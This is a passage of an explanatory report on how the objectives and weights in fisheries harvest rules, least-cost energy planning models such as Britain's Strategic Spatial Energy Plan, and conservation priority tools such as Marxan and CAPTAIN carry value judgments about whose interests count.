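Many participants treated the workshops as a negotiation. They knew that the Council would use their answers to make policy and that others in the room wanted the opposite. Feeney and colleagues report that several were reluctant to state their preferences in public and others exaggerated theirs. People became more willing to share their preferences once they realised the aim was to find rules that met their criteria. The paper doesn't say how many people exaggerated or by how much, so nobody can correct the recorded preferences for the exaggeration.

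Honest answers could also mislead. When an analyst asked herring fishers how often a "fishery closure" would be tolerable, they said quite often. They were thinking of the familiar kind, when boats reach the quota partway through a year and stop, but the analyst meant a quota of zero for the whole year. The fishers were alarmed when they found out. If nobody had noticed the misunderstanding, the Council would have had a record of the industry accepting a risk it strongly opposed.

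Several people left partway through the first workshop. Some participants had come to discuss local depletion, the idea that heavy fishing can empty a few square miles of herring for days or weeks, leaving nothing for tuna, whales and the businesses that depend on them. The rule under discussion set one annual limit for the whole stock, from Maine to New Jersey, and the models could not represent smaller areas or shorter periods. The Council was considering closed areas and seasons in parallel to address local depletion. This division of work was reasonable, but it meant that the evaluation could not reflect what these participants cared about most.

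Open attendance also brought in people the organisers say they probably wouldn't have thought to invite. Scientists from another federal agency supplied records of how well common terns, a seabird, were breeding and how much herring they ate. The team used these records to build a tern model, which affected the outcome more than any other predator model did.

### Catch, stability and predators

Holding the catch constant, or limiting changes in the quota to 15 per cent, generally gave the fleet steadier catches. But these rules also lowered the average catch, and under most of them terns bred poorly more often. The Council dropped all of them for one or both of these reasons. Stakeholders had asked for the 15 per cent figure, and Deroba and colleagues tested no other, though they point out that a different percentage might have struck a more agreeable balance.

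Fixing the quota for three or five years at a time gave short-term stability with smaller trade-offs. Many of these rules still achieved more than 90 per cent of the maximum sustainable yield with almost no closures. However, at similar catches, they more often left fewer spawning herring, and terns bred well in over 80 per cent of years rather than over 90 per cent. Since so many rules gave nearly the largest possible catch, the Council could choose among them on other grounds without reducing the fleet's catch by much.

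The predators as a group responded little to the choice of rule. That is weak evidence that herring fishing doesn't affect them, because the result depends on how the team linked each predator to herring:

| Predator | Link to herring in the model | Effect of the choice of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Common tern | Fewer chicks when total herring falls below about 400,000 tonnes | Some rules led to poor breeding |
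| Bluefin tuna | Faster growth when the average herring is heavier | Almost none |
| Spiny dogfish (a small shark) | Slightly better survival when herring are abundant | Almost none |
| Whales, seals and porpoises | No comparable model, for lack of data | Not tested |

For terns, the trend behind the link was not statistically significant, and few observations came from years with little herring. For dogfish, the team assumed a link because the data showed no clear mechanism. A separate food-web model suggested that more herring might bring marine mammals modest and uncertain benefits, but the team could not use it to compare rules. Whale-watching businesses had been asking managers since at least 2000 to consider what whales eat, but whales had a weight of zero in the comparison because nobody had the data to set a different weight.

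### From 5,460 rules to one

In April 2017 the managers unanimously approved a shortlist of ten rules. That September they declined to name a favourite, to avoid influencing the public comments due the following spring. A new stock assessment in 2018 showed that herring were in decline, and the choice of rule now had large short-term consequences. A presentation on the case, published by the Regional Fishery Management Councils, lists catch limits of 17,700, 14,500, 2,000 and zero tonnes under four of the options and describes a shift in focus "from Ecosystem to Economics".

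In September 2018 the Council recommended a variant of one of the ten, with the settings described above (80 per cent of F<sub>MSY</sub>, 50 per cent and 10 per cent). Feeney and colleagues call it a slight variation that balances many objectives. The presentation is more critical. It states that the variant was "not fully evaluated against performance metrics" and that it was unclear how well the variant accounted for herring's role in the ecosystem.

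Both descriptions can be right. Deroba and colleagues tested all three settings, so this combination must have been one of the 1,360 in the original simulations. But it was not among the ten rules that staff then analysed in detail for the public. The evaluation helped Council members understand the trade-offs better, and some of them used its results at the final meeting. The members still made the last adjustment themselves, with short-term catch projections available to them.

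### The rule and the stock since then

The National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency that turns Council decisions into regulations, declared the herring stock overfished in October 2020. The stock's rebuilding plan, which follows the new rule, originally had a recovery target of 2026. The agency moved that date to 2028 and then, in its *2025-2027 Atlantic Herring Specifications*, to 2031.

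| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US catch (tonnes) | 45,527 | 3,265 |
| US and Canadian catch (tonnes) | 58,953 | 7,149 |
| Fishing rate (the overfishing limit is 0.272) | 1.656 | 0.121 |
| Spawning herring (tonnes) | 21,075 | 35,258 |

Spawning herring in 2025 were at 19 per cent of the target, but the rule probably did not cause the shortfall. In 2018, before the rule applied, the fishing rate was about six times the current overfishing limit, and the Northeast Fisheries Science Center says cuts in US catches have prevented overfishing since. The main problem is that too few young herring have joined the stock for years, and nobody has a definitive explanation.

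The 2016 simulations could not show how a rule would cope with that. They tested different assumptions about growth and natural deaths, but held these constant throughout each 150-year run. Good and bad years for young fish followed one another almost at random, so long stretches of bad years would have been rare. Feeney and colleagues recommend scheduled reviews of such evaluations, in case the real stock has moved outside the conditions tested.

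The Center's projections show the stock tripling by 2027 and passing the target by 2030 if managers keep to the rule. The projections assume that the supply of young fish returns to average at once, and the Center warns that they are likely too optimistic if it doesn't. The projected catch for 2027 is 6,222 tonnes. This includes an assumed catch of 5,283 tonnes by fixed gear such as weirs, nearly all of it Canadian, which would leave about 940 tonnes for the mobile fleet under the rule.

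Scientists can also change the trade-off by revising the target, even if the rule stays the same. Reviewers of the 2026 assessment recommended more work on which periods of herring history the reference points should reflect. If scientists decided that poor years were now normal and halved the target, the same 26,102 tonnes of herring projected for 2026 would be 28 per cent of it. The formula would then give a fishing rate of about 0.096, more than four times the rate under the existing target.

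Administrative delays can affect a catch limit as much as the formula does. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Atlantic Herring Management Board* (2026) records that in October 2025 state managers did not know whether the 2026 limit for the inshore Gulf of Maine would be 2,640 or 783 tonnes. That depended on whether the federal government published its new limits in time. It published them in time, that December, and the higher limit applied.

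### Would a different committee have chosen differently?

Council members made the final choice of herring rule, so the outcome may have depended on who they were. *Does membership matter?* (Pascoe and Dichmont, 2017) tested this idea for fisheries committees in general. It pooled three Australian surveys in which 209 people compared environmental, economic and social objectives in pairs. Each person's answers produced a weight for each of the three objectives. The respondents were fisheries managers, commercial and recreational fishers, scientists, economists, social scientists and staff of environmental organisations.

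The simulated committees chose among six options. Each option improved one objective by one point, worsened another by one point and left the third unchanged. A member's score for an option was the weight on the objective that improved minus the weight on the one that got worse, and the committee chose the option with the highest total. Pascoe and Dichmont filled each type of committee 2,000 times with people drawn at random from the relevant groups. No committee ever chose an option that harmed the environment, and only three options were ever chosen:

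| Committee | Environment up, social down | Environment up, economy down | Economy up, social down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 100% | – | – |
| One manager and one commercial fisher | 93.2% | 6.8% | – |
| One member from each of six groups | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Australian advisory committee | 97.8% | – | 2.2% |
| Gulf of Mexico council (17 members) | 100% | – | – |
| Five commercial fishers | 76.4% | 3.3% | 20.4% |
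| Ten commercial fishers | 82.1% | 0.3% | 17.6% |

Mixed committees nearly always chose the same option, whoever sat on them. Membership mattered more when the industry managed itself, with about one in five committees of fishers putting economic gains first. Most fishers' committees still chose to improve the environment, contrary to the common expectation that fishers would vote for more fishing.

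The design makes this agreement look stronger than it is. Every option exchanges one point for one point, so the committee always improves the objective with the largest total weight and sacrifices the one with the smallest, however far apart the totals are. Suppose one person gives environmental, economic and social objectives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30. Both would choose the first option in the table. If the same environmental gain came with a social loss of two points instead of one, the first person would still accept it (0.5 − 0.4 is positive) and the second would refuse (0.38 − 0.6 is negative). Real plans involve gains and losses of different sizes, so committees would probably disagree more often.

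Pascoe and Dichmont also tested a direct choice between economic and social gains, with no environmental effect. In one example, six members split three against three and their scores almost cancelled out, leaving a total of 0.003 in favour of the economic option. The social scientist felt much more strongly than anyone else and might have swayed the rest. Fewer than 10 per cent of the runs were this close.

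That example relates to the simulation's main limitation: members never persuade or intimidate one another, and all have equal influence. Pascoe and Dichmont suggest that complaints about industry having too many seats may be unfounded. Their results support this for the number of seats, but can't show whether industry members dominate the discussion, because the model doesn't include any. Real members are also not a random sample of their group, since whoever appoints them may prefer people with firm views. The weights used for the Gulf of Mexico council also came from Australians.

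In almost every run, the committee accepted a social loss. Pascoe and Dichmont think this may reflect the rules of the time as much as anyone's lasting values. Social objectives had no formal status in Australia's federal fisheries, but an economic target had applied since 2007. They expect that people surveyed later might give social outcomes more weight. If they are right, changing an agency's official objectives could affect the result more than changing its committees' members.

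### Training a rule for a chosen goal

People proposed the candidate rules in the herring case, and the simulation only tested them. A program can also search for a rule itself. *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to search for rules for walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers in Alberta, Canada, catch under a licence lottery at about 30 lakes.

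Walleye numbers are hard to manage because they depend on rare bumper years. In the model, each year has a 2.5 per cent chance of producing 10 to 30 times the normal number of young fish. Every simulated year, the program received a survey estimate of the stock and chose what share of the fish to harvest. One version also received the average weight of the fish, which helps distinguish many small fish from a few large ones. Training ran for 6 million simulated years, which took a little under two hours on one graphics processor.

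The researchers trained separate rules for three goals:

- **Total catch:** the reward is the weight of fish caught.
- **Steady catch:** the reward is each year's catch raised to the power 0.6. Two tonnes in one year and none in the next earn 1.5 points, but one tonne in each year earns 2.
- **Trophy fish:** only fish more than ten years old count.

They compared the trained rules with simpler ones, including the three-setting rule, both with standard settings based on Canadian guidance and with settings that a computer had optimised for each goal. The scores below are averages over 500 runs of 1,000 years and are comparable only within a column.

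| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same harvest share every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Three settings, standard | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Three settings, optimised | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Trained, stock estimate only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Trained, stock estimate and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

When the goal was total or steady catch, machine learning did no better than a well-tuned rule with three settings, and information on the average weight of the fish did not help. For trophy fish, however, the program that used average weight scored about 30 per cent higher than any other rule. Whether that information is worth using therefore depends on what anglers value, and testing only for total catch would have suggested that managers could ignore it.

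After a bumper year for young fish, the best trophy rule stops harvesting until those fish are old enough to count towards the trophy goal, then takes about three-quarters of the catchable fish in a short burst. The rules for steady catch instead take around 12 per cent every year. Each column of the table covers only rules trained or tuned for that column's goal, so the table doesn't show how much ordinary catch a lake would lose under the trophy rule.

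Total catches under the two trained rules and the optimised three-setting rule are within 2 per cent of one another, although the rules produce quite different fishing patterns. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues conclude that managers have considerable freedom to pursue other goals even where the law requires them to maximise yield. That freedom is useful only if someone asks the people affected which other goals matter to them.

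The researchers acknowledge that defining such measures usually involves stakeholders, but they left that process out of their study and chose the power of 0.6 and the ten-year threshold themselves. That was enough for a test in simulation. Alberta's managers set their actual limits from autumn net surveys, using a simpler system of indicators. Before adopting a trained rule, they would have to ask anglers whether a chance at a very large walleye is worth several years without taking any fish home.

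## What does a least-cost energy model count, and who decided that?

Energy planners usually give their software a single objective, the lowest total cost. That total is a weighted sum in which the prices are the weights. Someone chose or forecast each price, and anything without a price has a weight of zero. Minimising the total therefore involves trade-offs, though these can be harder to see than in fisheries, where managers know they are weighing catches against fish left in the sea.

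### What goes into the total

An energy system model is a mathematical programme that works out which power stations, stores and power lines to build and how hard to run them in each hour. In simplified form, its objective function is:

yearly cost = capital charges + upkeep + fuel + carbon price × emissions + outage price × unmet demand

The solver searches for the lowest total cost that meets a set of constraints. In every hour and every region, supply plus any unmet demand must equal the electricity people want. No plant can produce more than its capacity and the weather allow, no line can carry more than its limit, and total emissions must stay under a cap.

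The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public corporation, is using a model of this kind to prepare Great Britain's Strategic Spatial Energy Plan, which will recommend what to build, and in which broad zones, between 2030 and 2050. The UK, Scottish and Welsh governments commissioned the plan in October 2024. NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan Methodology* (2025) describes an economic model that divides the country into 17 zones and minimises the total cost of electricity and hydrogen, subject to emissions and reliability targets.

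When a model minimises only cost, a small difference in cost can determine where everything is built. Suppose wind power costs £50 a megawatt-hour on an unspoilt ridge and £51 on old industrial land, and either site has room for all the turbines. The model puts every turbine on the ridge. Moving them would add £1 a megawatt-hour, and an official can make the model do so by pricing the damage to the view or by adding a constraint that bans turbines on the ridge. Otherwise the model ignores the view, even if everyone who lives near it would gladly pay the extra pound.

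Because it is a sum, the total cost also doesn't show who pays. Most energy demand is an input too. The British model can move some consumption to cheaper hours, but it takes the overall amount from government projections, so it can't select a plan in which the country uses less energy.

### The discount rate

Most of the cost of a wind farm or a nuclear plant comes before it produces anything, while a gas plant's owner pays for fuel year by year. To compare them, modellers turn the construction cost into a level yearly charge, like the payments on a mortgage:

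yearly charge = construction cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>)

Here *r* is the discount rate and *n* is the plant's life in years. A plant that costs 1,000 euros per kilowatt and lasts 30 years has an annual cost of 51 euros per kilowatt at a rate of 3 per cent and 89 euros at 8 per cent.

That difference can change which plant the model selects. Suppose another plant supplies the same electricity and also lasts 30 years. For each kilowatt of capacity, it costs only 300 euros to build, and each year it uses 50 euros of fuel and emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

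| Yearly cost per kilowatt (euros) | 3%, no carbon price | 8%, no carbon price | 8%, carbon at €30 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-heavy plant | **51** | 89 | **89** |
| Fuel-heavy plant | 65 | **77** | 101 |

Without a carbon price, raising the discount rate to just under 6 per cent makes the fuel-heavy plant the cheaper one, with no change to either plant.

The right discount rate depends on what the calculation is for. A company that has to pay its lenders and shareholders 8 per cent faces a real cost, and a model that ignored it would recommend plants nobody would finance. But using 8 per cent to judge the public interest means that a euro of cost in 30 years' time counts as only 10 cents today. At 3 per cent it would count as 41 cents. A government can accept 8 per cent as a forecast of what investors will demand without accepting it as a judgment about future generations, but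 a model with one rate uses it for both.

The British model uses the weighted average cost of capital, which is the average return that lenders and shareholders require. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) is the main supplier of cost data. In December 2025, DESNZ's *SSEP timings letter to NESO* (2025) called for modelling that reflected updated generation costs, including the cost of capital, and newer expectations of demand. DESNZ and NESO decided to run the model again, and NESO delayed the final plan from late 2026 to autumn 2027.

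### Carbon and power cuts

In the table, a carbon price above about 15 euros a tonne makes the capital-heavy plant the cheaper option again at a rate of 8 per cent. Under an emissions trading scheme, legislators set the number of permits and traders settle the price. A planning model needs prices for decades ahead, so it must use someone's forecast or an official value. For the British plan, DESNZ supplies the emissions and commodity data. The European Union also influences the model, because NESO includes the charge that EU carbon border rules put on electricity exported from Britain to the EU.

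A carbon price matters less when the model also has a binding cap on the same emissions. The solver already has to cut emissions to meet the cap, and the cap's shadow price is the cost per tonne of doing so. If an analyst adds a modest carbon price, the shadow price falls by the same amount and the plan doesn't change. All the British pathways (NESO's word for the alternative plans) must reach net zero by 2050, so that legal target and the carbon budgets leading up to it contain much of the judgment about climate.

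The price of a power cut, which the industry calls the value of lost load, works in the same way. Suppose a backup plant costs £60 a year per kilowatt and would run for only three hours a year, so each kilowatt-hour of lost supply it prevents costs £20. If the model prices a lost kilowatt-hour at £15, the least-cost plan leaves out the plant and allows the power cuts. If the price is £25, the plan includes the plant. A single price also gives the same value to a kilowatt-hour that would heat a cold flat and one that would light a shop sign.

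The UK government's reliability standard for electricity allows an expected three hours of supply shortfall a year. Setting such a standard also implies a price for unmet demand, which would be about £20 a kilowatt-hour if backup cost what it does in this example. NESO lists the value of lost load among the model's costs, but it allows no unmet electricity demand in the step that decides what to build, which amounts to an infinite price. It then tests the resulting system against the three-hour standard in a more detailed simulation. Hydrogen has no national standard, so an assumed price for unmet demand determines how much shortfall the model accepts.

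### Adding a fairness rule

A least-cost model builds where wind, sun or land is cheapest, so a few regions can end up with most of the plants. Modellers can spread them out with an extra constraint or objective, but they have to decide what counts as an equal share. Suppose a country needs 10 million megawatt-hours of wind power a year and power lines cost nothing. The north, with a fifth of the population, can produce it for £40 a megawatt-hour and the south for £50.

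| Rule | North's share | Yearly cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 100% | £400 million | – |
| Equal shares for the two regions | 50% | £450 million | 12.5% |
| Shares in proportion to population | 20% | £480 million | 20% |

Sasse and Trutnevyte (2020), in *Regional impacts of electricity system transition in Central Europe until 2035*, studied this conflict by modelling 100 scenarios across 650 regions of six countries and comparing their effects on costs, jobs, emissions and land use. The cheapest scenarios concentrated the effects in certain places. Those that made regional costs most equal spread the effects more evenly but made them larger overall. No scenario was best on cost, equality and renewable output at once. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, point out that Sasse and Trutnevyte defined the objectives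 without involving stakeholders. The study can therefore show that equality and cost conflict, but not whether people in those regions want this kind of equality.

Spreading electricity generation more evenly between countries may add little cost. In *Costs of regional equity and autarky in a renewable European power system*, Neumann (2021) modelled plans that required each country to generate at least a set share of the electricity it uses over a year. Much more even plans cost less than 4 per cent extra, as long as countries could still trade power from hour to hour. Making countries fully self-sufficient, with no transmission between them, cost far more. Most of that extra cost came from losing the ability to share power when the wind drops, rather than from distributing generation more fairly.

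Equal shares are also only one idea of fairness. Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024), in *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs*, applied several fairness principles to a model of Europe's electricity in 2050. One put more of the burden on countries with high past emissions, and another put more on countries with a greater ability to pay. The principles led to markedly different results for where to build. A review by Vågerö and Zeyringer (2023), *Can we optimise for justice?*, found that energy models deal mostly with how benefits and burdens are distributed and much less with who takes part in the decision.

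Before applying any of these principles, a modeller has to decide whether a power plant is a burden or a benefit. A rule that gives every region the same number of turbines per person makes sense if turbines are mainly a nuisance. If they bring rent and jobs, a poor region may want more than its share. (Modellers can also leave the rule open and look for fairer plans among those that cost somewhat more than the cheapest. Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) gave residents of an Arctic town such a choice in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, and the residents consistently moved away from the lowest cost.)

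### Dams in the Amazon

Modellers can keep each kind of environmental damage as a separate objective, rather than converting it into money, and compute the Pareto front. *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion* (Flecker et al., 2022) did this for 158 existing dams and 351 proposed ones. The proposed dams alone can be combined in more than 10<sup>105</sup> ways.

Computer scientists in the team developed the method as artificial intelligence research. It relies on the way a river system branches like a tree. The program starts with the small tributaries, lists the good combinations of dams on each, and merges the lists wherever two rivers meet. At each junction it discards combinations that others dominate. It also rounds the scores to keep the lists short enough to handle, so the result is an approximate front with a known limit on the error.

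The objectives were energy output and five kinds of environmental harm: changes to river flow, broken connections between rivers, trapped sediment, loss of fish diversity and greenhouse gas emissions. Flecker and colleagues found that building dams one at a time, without a plan for the whole basin, had done more damage than was needed to produce the same amount of energy. They also found that the choice of objectives mattered a great deal, because a plan chosen to limit one kind of harm could do badly on another.

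Researchers made that choice, and their list is almost the reverse of a least-cost model's. It contains five environmental objectives but omits construction cost and the number of people the reservoirs would displace. A government that chose a dam plan from this front would still have to check both, and might find that a plan the program discarded does better on them. The front also covers several countries that each license their own dams, so no single authority could adopt a plan from it. Flecker and colleagues therefore call for cooperation among the Amazonian nations.

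### How the British plan handles landscape and nature

NESO keeps landscape, wildlife and other uses of land and sea out of the cost formula and protects them with limits. For each technology, its analysts work through four steps:

1. They remove areas where physical conditions, the law or existing uses rule the technology out.
2. They score what remains. An area scores worse if it contains something important that the technology would harm, such as a habitat or a valued view. It scores better if it has, for example, strong wind or a nearby grid connection.
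3. They set a threshold, drop the areas that fail it, and convert the rest into a maximum capacity that the cost model may build in each zone.
4. They vary the threshold and run the cost model again to see how the total changes.

The last step estimates what protection costs. NESO plans to base the threshold on advice from stakeholders and experts. Its method leaves open whether to apply the threshold to the overall score or only to the harm. If it applies to the overall score, strong winds at a site can make up for damage to habitat there.

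People outside NESO had some influence on the scoring. NESO (2025) says stakeholders helped to shape the framework, starting in May 2024. NESO also ran 40 focus groups and two opinion surveys of more than 9,000 people.

NESO then scores the model's results from 0 to 100 on cost and on spatial impact. In each scenario, the cheapest result scores 100 for cost and the most expensive scores 0, and the results with the least and most spatial impact set the ends of the other scale. Because the scales are set separately for each scenario, a point can be worth a different sum of money in each, so the scores are a poor guide to trade-offs across scenarios. NESO intends to weight the scores only if a result looks undeliverable. Swing weighting, one of the two methods it names, would account for the differences between scales if people reconsidered the weights for each scenario.

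NESO's method links impact on people and nature to whether a plan is "deliverable". NESO argues that plans with a greater impact are harder to build because they are less likely to get consent. This practical argument is probably persuasive to a government in a hurry, but it gives less protection to places whose loss wouldn't delay a plan. Separate environmental assessments, which the law requires for the draft plan, cover some of that gap.

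NESO's economic model leaves out the cost of environmental mitigation and compensation, such as replanting woodland, because nobody has suitable data for the whole country, according to its *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) FAQs*. A site that would need expensive compensation therefore looks cheaper than it is. The model also omits the economic effect of new infrastructure on existing users of land and sea, such as fishing fleets, which NESO considers only through its maps. Regen, a non-profit energy organisation, has objected that social and environmental factors tend to be qualitative, and asked NESO to show how the plan would affect different groups.

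### Who decides, and what the public will see

The judgments in the plan belong to several bodies:

| Judgment | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which technologies the model places on the map | NESO, in agreement with the UK government and the energy regulator, Ofgem |
| Most costs, build rates and demand | DESNZ |
| Reserve margins, the price of a capacity shortage, zones and map data | NESO |
| Approval of the method | UK Energy Secretary and Ofgem |
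| Later changes to the method | A committee of NESO, DESNZ, Ofgem and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Which pathways to put forward | NESO, with direction from that committee and advisory groups |
| Which pathway becomes the draft plan | UK Energy Secretary, after hearing from Scottish and Welsh ministers and Ofgem |

DESNZ supplies 11 of the 16 groups of input data and shares responsibility for a twelfth. The department therefore provides most of the prices that determine which pathways look cheap, and its minister chooses the pathway. This is acceptable because an elected government is an obvious body to make such choices, but it makes publishing the inputs more important. NESO publishes a list of its data sources but keeps some of the costs confidential for commercial reasons.

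The government also requires the model to include the projects in its plan for clean power by 2030, and other projects with certain kinds of public or regulatory backing. The solver therefore never tests whether a different set would be better.

NESO consulted on a draft of the method for five weeks and received 137 responses before Miliband (2025), as Energy Secretary, accepted it in *SSEP methodology SoS letter of approval*. Officials have since changed the method. The original commission asked for a separate "low regrets" pathway, made up of infrastructure that would be useful in most plausible futures. NESO (2026) proposed including advice on low-regrets infrastructure in every pathway instead, the committee agreed, and a letter of 28 April, *Assessing low regrets actions in the Strategic Spatial Energy Plan* (2026), confirmed the change. The Energy Secretary will still get this advice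 but can no longer choose a separate low-regrets pathway.

NESO's *SSEP methodology addendum* replaces the original robustness test with capacity ranges and a single "planning line". The ranges show investors and planning authorities how uncertain the figures are. The planning line gives one figure for each technology in each zone, and network planners will use it to decide which power lines the country needs. For people who live along a possible route, the choice of planning line may matter more than the width of the ranges.

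NESO narrowed a long list of pathways to six using "critical success factors" and the plan's objectives, after discussing the process with its governance groups. NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) External Governance Quarterly Summary* (2026) records that it put the draft pathways through two rounds of appraisal between April and June 2026 and changed some to reduce risks such as late delivery. The report on the six pathways was due to reach the Energy Secretary in summer 2026, and public consultation on the draft plan is scheduled for early 2027.

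The report on the six pathways is confidential, and the public cannot comment on them before the Energy Secretary chooses one. Respondents to the 2024–25 consultation asked for a chance to do so, but NESO says the three governments would have to change the commission to allow it. Working groups and representatives of community organisations influenced the options, but everyone else will first see a single draft and its supporting evidence. An environmental report published with the draft will also assess the other pathways, so readers will be able to compare how much each would harm nature. They would also need the costs of the five rejected pathways to judge how much extra cost the Energy Secretary accepted to avoid that harm, or how much harm the Energy Secretary accepted to save money.

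## Whose interests appear on conservation and restoration priority maps?

Conservation planners use maps to find the land or sea that most needs protection, whereas Britain's energy planners use them to keep power stations away from valued land. Most of the conservation planners' data describe wildlife, but they also need a measure of what people lose when an area is protected. This measure usually gets less attention than the species data, though it can determine whose fields or fishing grounds end up in the plan.

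### How Marxan chooses sites

The most widely used program for this work is Marxan, according to Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*. A planner first divides the region into planning units, for example squares 5 kilometres across, and records which species live in each. The planner then sets a target for every species, such as protecting 10 per cent of its range, and gives every unit a cost. Marxan searches for the set of units with the lowest score:

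score = cost of the chosen units + *b* × length of their outer boundary + penalties for missed targets + penalty for going over budget

Scattered reserves have long edges and are hard to manage, so a higher *b* gives fewer, more compact blocks. The budget penalty is optional.

The program searches by simulated annealing. It starts with a random set of units and makes small random changes. It keeps every change that improves the score and, early on, some that worsen it, which helps it avoid stopping at the first decent plan. The result may not be the best possible, so planners run the search many times and map how often each unit appears in the resulting plans.

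An invented example shows how much the cost figures matter. A planner wants to protect at least one square kilometre where a rare frog lives and at least one where a rare orchid grows. The three candidate squares do not touch each other.

| Square | Species | Yearly crop profit | Households farming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate | Frog and orchid | £90,000 | 2 |
| Eastern smallholdings | Frog | £30,000 | 40 |
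| Western smallholdings | Orchid | £35,000 | 50 |

The plan that minimises lost crop profit takes both sets of smallholdings, at a loss of £65,000, and 90 households lose their land. If the tool instead minimises the number of households affected, it takes the estate and affects two. Both plans meet the same targets for the frog and the orchid.

The penalties can have similar effects. Two separate squares have 8 kilometres of boundary and one has 4, so if *b* is above £6,250 a kilometre, the estate has the lowest score even when cost means crop profit. An ecologist might choose a value that high purely to get a compact reserve. The plan with the lowest score can also miss a target if the penalty for missing it is too small. Suppose *b* is zero, and the penalty is £50,000 for the frog but only £20,000 for the orchid. Protecting the eastern smallholdings alone then gives the lowest score, which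 leaves the orchid unprotected. Planners can prevent this by setting the penalties high enough.

### What CAPTAIN's reward contains

Marxan normally produces a plan for a single point in time, although people keep clearing land and the climate keeps changing. Silvestro and colleagues built CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence) to make conservation decisions over time. It uses reinforcement learning in a simulated world where species reproduce, spread and die as human disturbance and temperatures rise.

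At each step, the program receives information about every planning unit, such as how many unprotected species it contains and how much of the remaining budget it would use. A neural network turns this into a probability for each unit, and the program chooses one to protect. To train the network, the researchers make many slightly altered copies, run a full simulation with each, and shift the original's parameters towards those of the copies that earned higher rewards. They can then apply the trained network to real data.

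The reward is normally the total value of the species that survive to the end. If every species has the same value, maximising the reward means preventing as many extinctions as possible. A user can instead value species by their evolutionary distinctiveness or market price, or base the reward on the area protected.

Silvestro and colleagues compared three of these rewards, each over 250 simulations. When every species had equal value, CAPTAIN did 26 per cent better at preventing extinctions than protecting units at random. When the reward was the commercial value of the surviving species, it reduced species losses by only 10.9 per cent. When the reward was area, it protected 27.6 per cent more cells than the random policy by buying the cheapest ones, but lost 13.6 per cent more species. The last result is a warning for governments, whose international conservation targets have largely been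 percentages of land and sea to protect.

### A test on CAPTAIN's terms

CAPTAIN also did better than Marxan in the team's tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All units chosen at once, 250 simulations | CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64% of runs; average improvement 9.2% |
| One unit chosen at each step, 250 simulations | CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 77.2% of runs; average improvement 18.5% |
| Real data on Madagascar's trees, 50 versions | Every species met its target in 68% of CAPTAIN's plans and at most 2% of Marxan's |

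The first two tests measured success by the number of species lost within a fixed budget, which is what the team had trained CAPTAIN to minimise. Marxan is usually used to meet a set of targets at the lowest cost. Silvestro and colleagues acknowledge this difference and used the budget penalty to make Marxan work within the same limit, but the tests still judged both programs on the task CAPTAIN was trained for.

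The Madagascar test is closer to Marxan's own task because it used targets. The data covered 1,517 tree species that grow nowhere else, across 22,394 squares. The budget was enough to protect at most a tenth of the squares, and the plan had to include at least 10 per cent of every species' range. CAPTAIN's advantage here is large, but a plan failed whether it left one species just short of its target or left hundreds short. The reported median share of each species' range protected was also higher for CAPTAIN, at 22 per cent against 14 per cent for Marxan. Marxan is not set up to exceed targets, because its formula gives no credit for doing so.

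These results are good evidence for a government that has a fixed sum to spend and wants to save as many species as possible. A government with a legal duty to protect a set share of every habitat would want to know which program meets that duty more cheaply, and the paper doesn't test that.

People affect the Madagascar plan only through a measure of human disturbance, which raises the cost of a square and lowers the chance that the data count a species as living there. This probably steers both programs away from busy farmland, but a forest that people use lightly, for honey or medicine, would look cheap to protect. Silvestro told The Conversation that the cultural value of land and the fair distribution of resources are matters for people rather than for AI programs. (Other researchers have since proposed training CAPTAIN on human feedback.)

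### A map for restoring the planet

The best-known dispute over priority maps concerns farmland. Strassburg, Iribarrem and colleagues (2020), in *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration*, ranked all the land that people have converted to crops or pasture, about 2.9 billion hectares, by how worthwhile it would be to return it to nature. They divided the world into squares about 5 kilometres across and used linear programming, which finds an exact optimum where Marxan's method may not. In simplified form, their model ranks land by:

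priority = (climate weight × carbon stored + biodiversity weight × extinction risk avoided) ÷ cost

They estimated the risk of extinction for each species from the share of its original habitat that is left:

extinction risk = 1 − (share of habitat left)<sup>0.25</sup>

Under this formula, restoring a species' habitat from 10 to 20 per cent of its original extent lowers its risk by 11 percentage points, while going from 80 to 90 per cent lowers it by only 3. Land therefore ranks highly where many species have lost most of their habitat, as they have in much of the tropics.

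Strassburg and colleagues' main finding was that restoring the top 15 per cent of this land, an area larger than India, could avoid 60 per cent of expected extinctions and absorb 299 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They first described that amount as 30 per cent of the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since the Industrial Revolution, but adjusted the comparison after critics called it misleading. Mongabay, an environmental news site, puts the amount at 14 per cent of all emissions since the nineteenth century.

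The choice of objectives changes the map considerably, even when the area restored stays at 15 per cent:

| Objective | Share of the greatest possible biodiversity benefit | Share of the greatest possible climate benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity | 100% | 73% |
| Climate | 65% | 100% |
| Biodiversity and climate | 95% | 89% |
| Lowest cost | 34% | 39% |
| All three | 91% | 82% |

Adding cost as a third objective makes restoration 27 per cent cheaper than under the plan for biodiversity and climate alone, with little loss of either benefit. This is a strong argument for combining objectives, provided the cost figure measures what people would lose.

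Strassburg and colleagues write that comparing biodiversity with carbon is "a subjective decision that must be made by decision-makers". They ran the model with ten different weightings of the two. The map that became famous shows only one weighting, which the researchers chose.

### What a poor farmer's hectare costs

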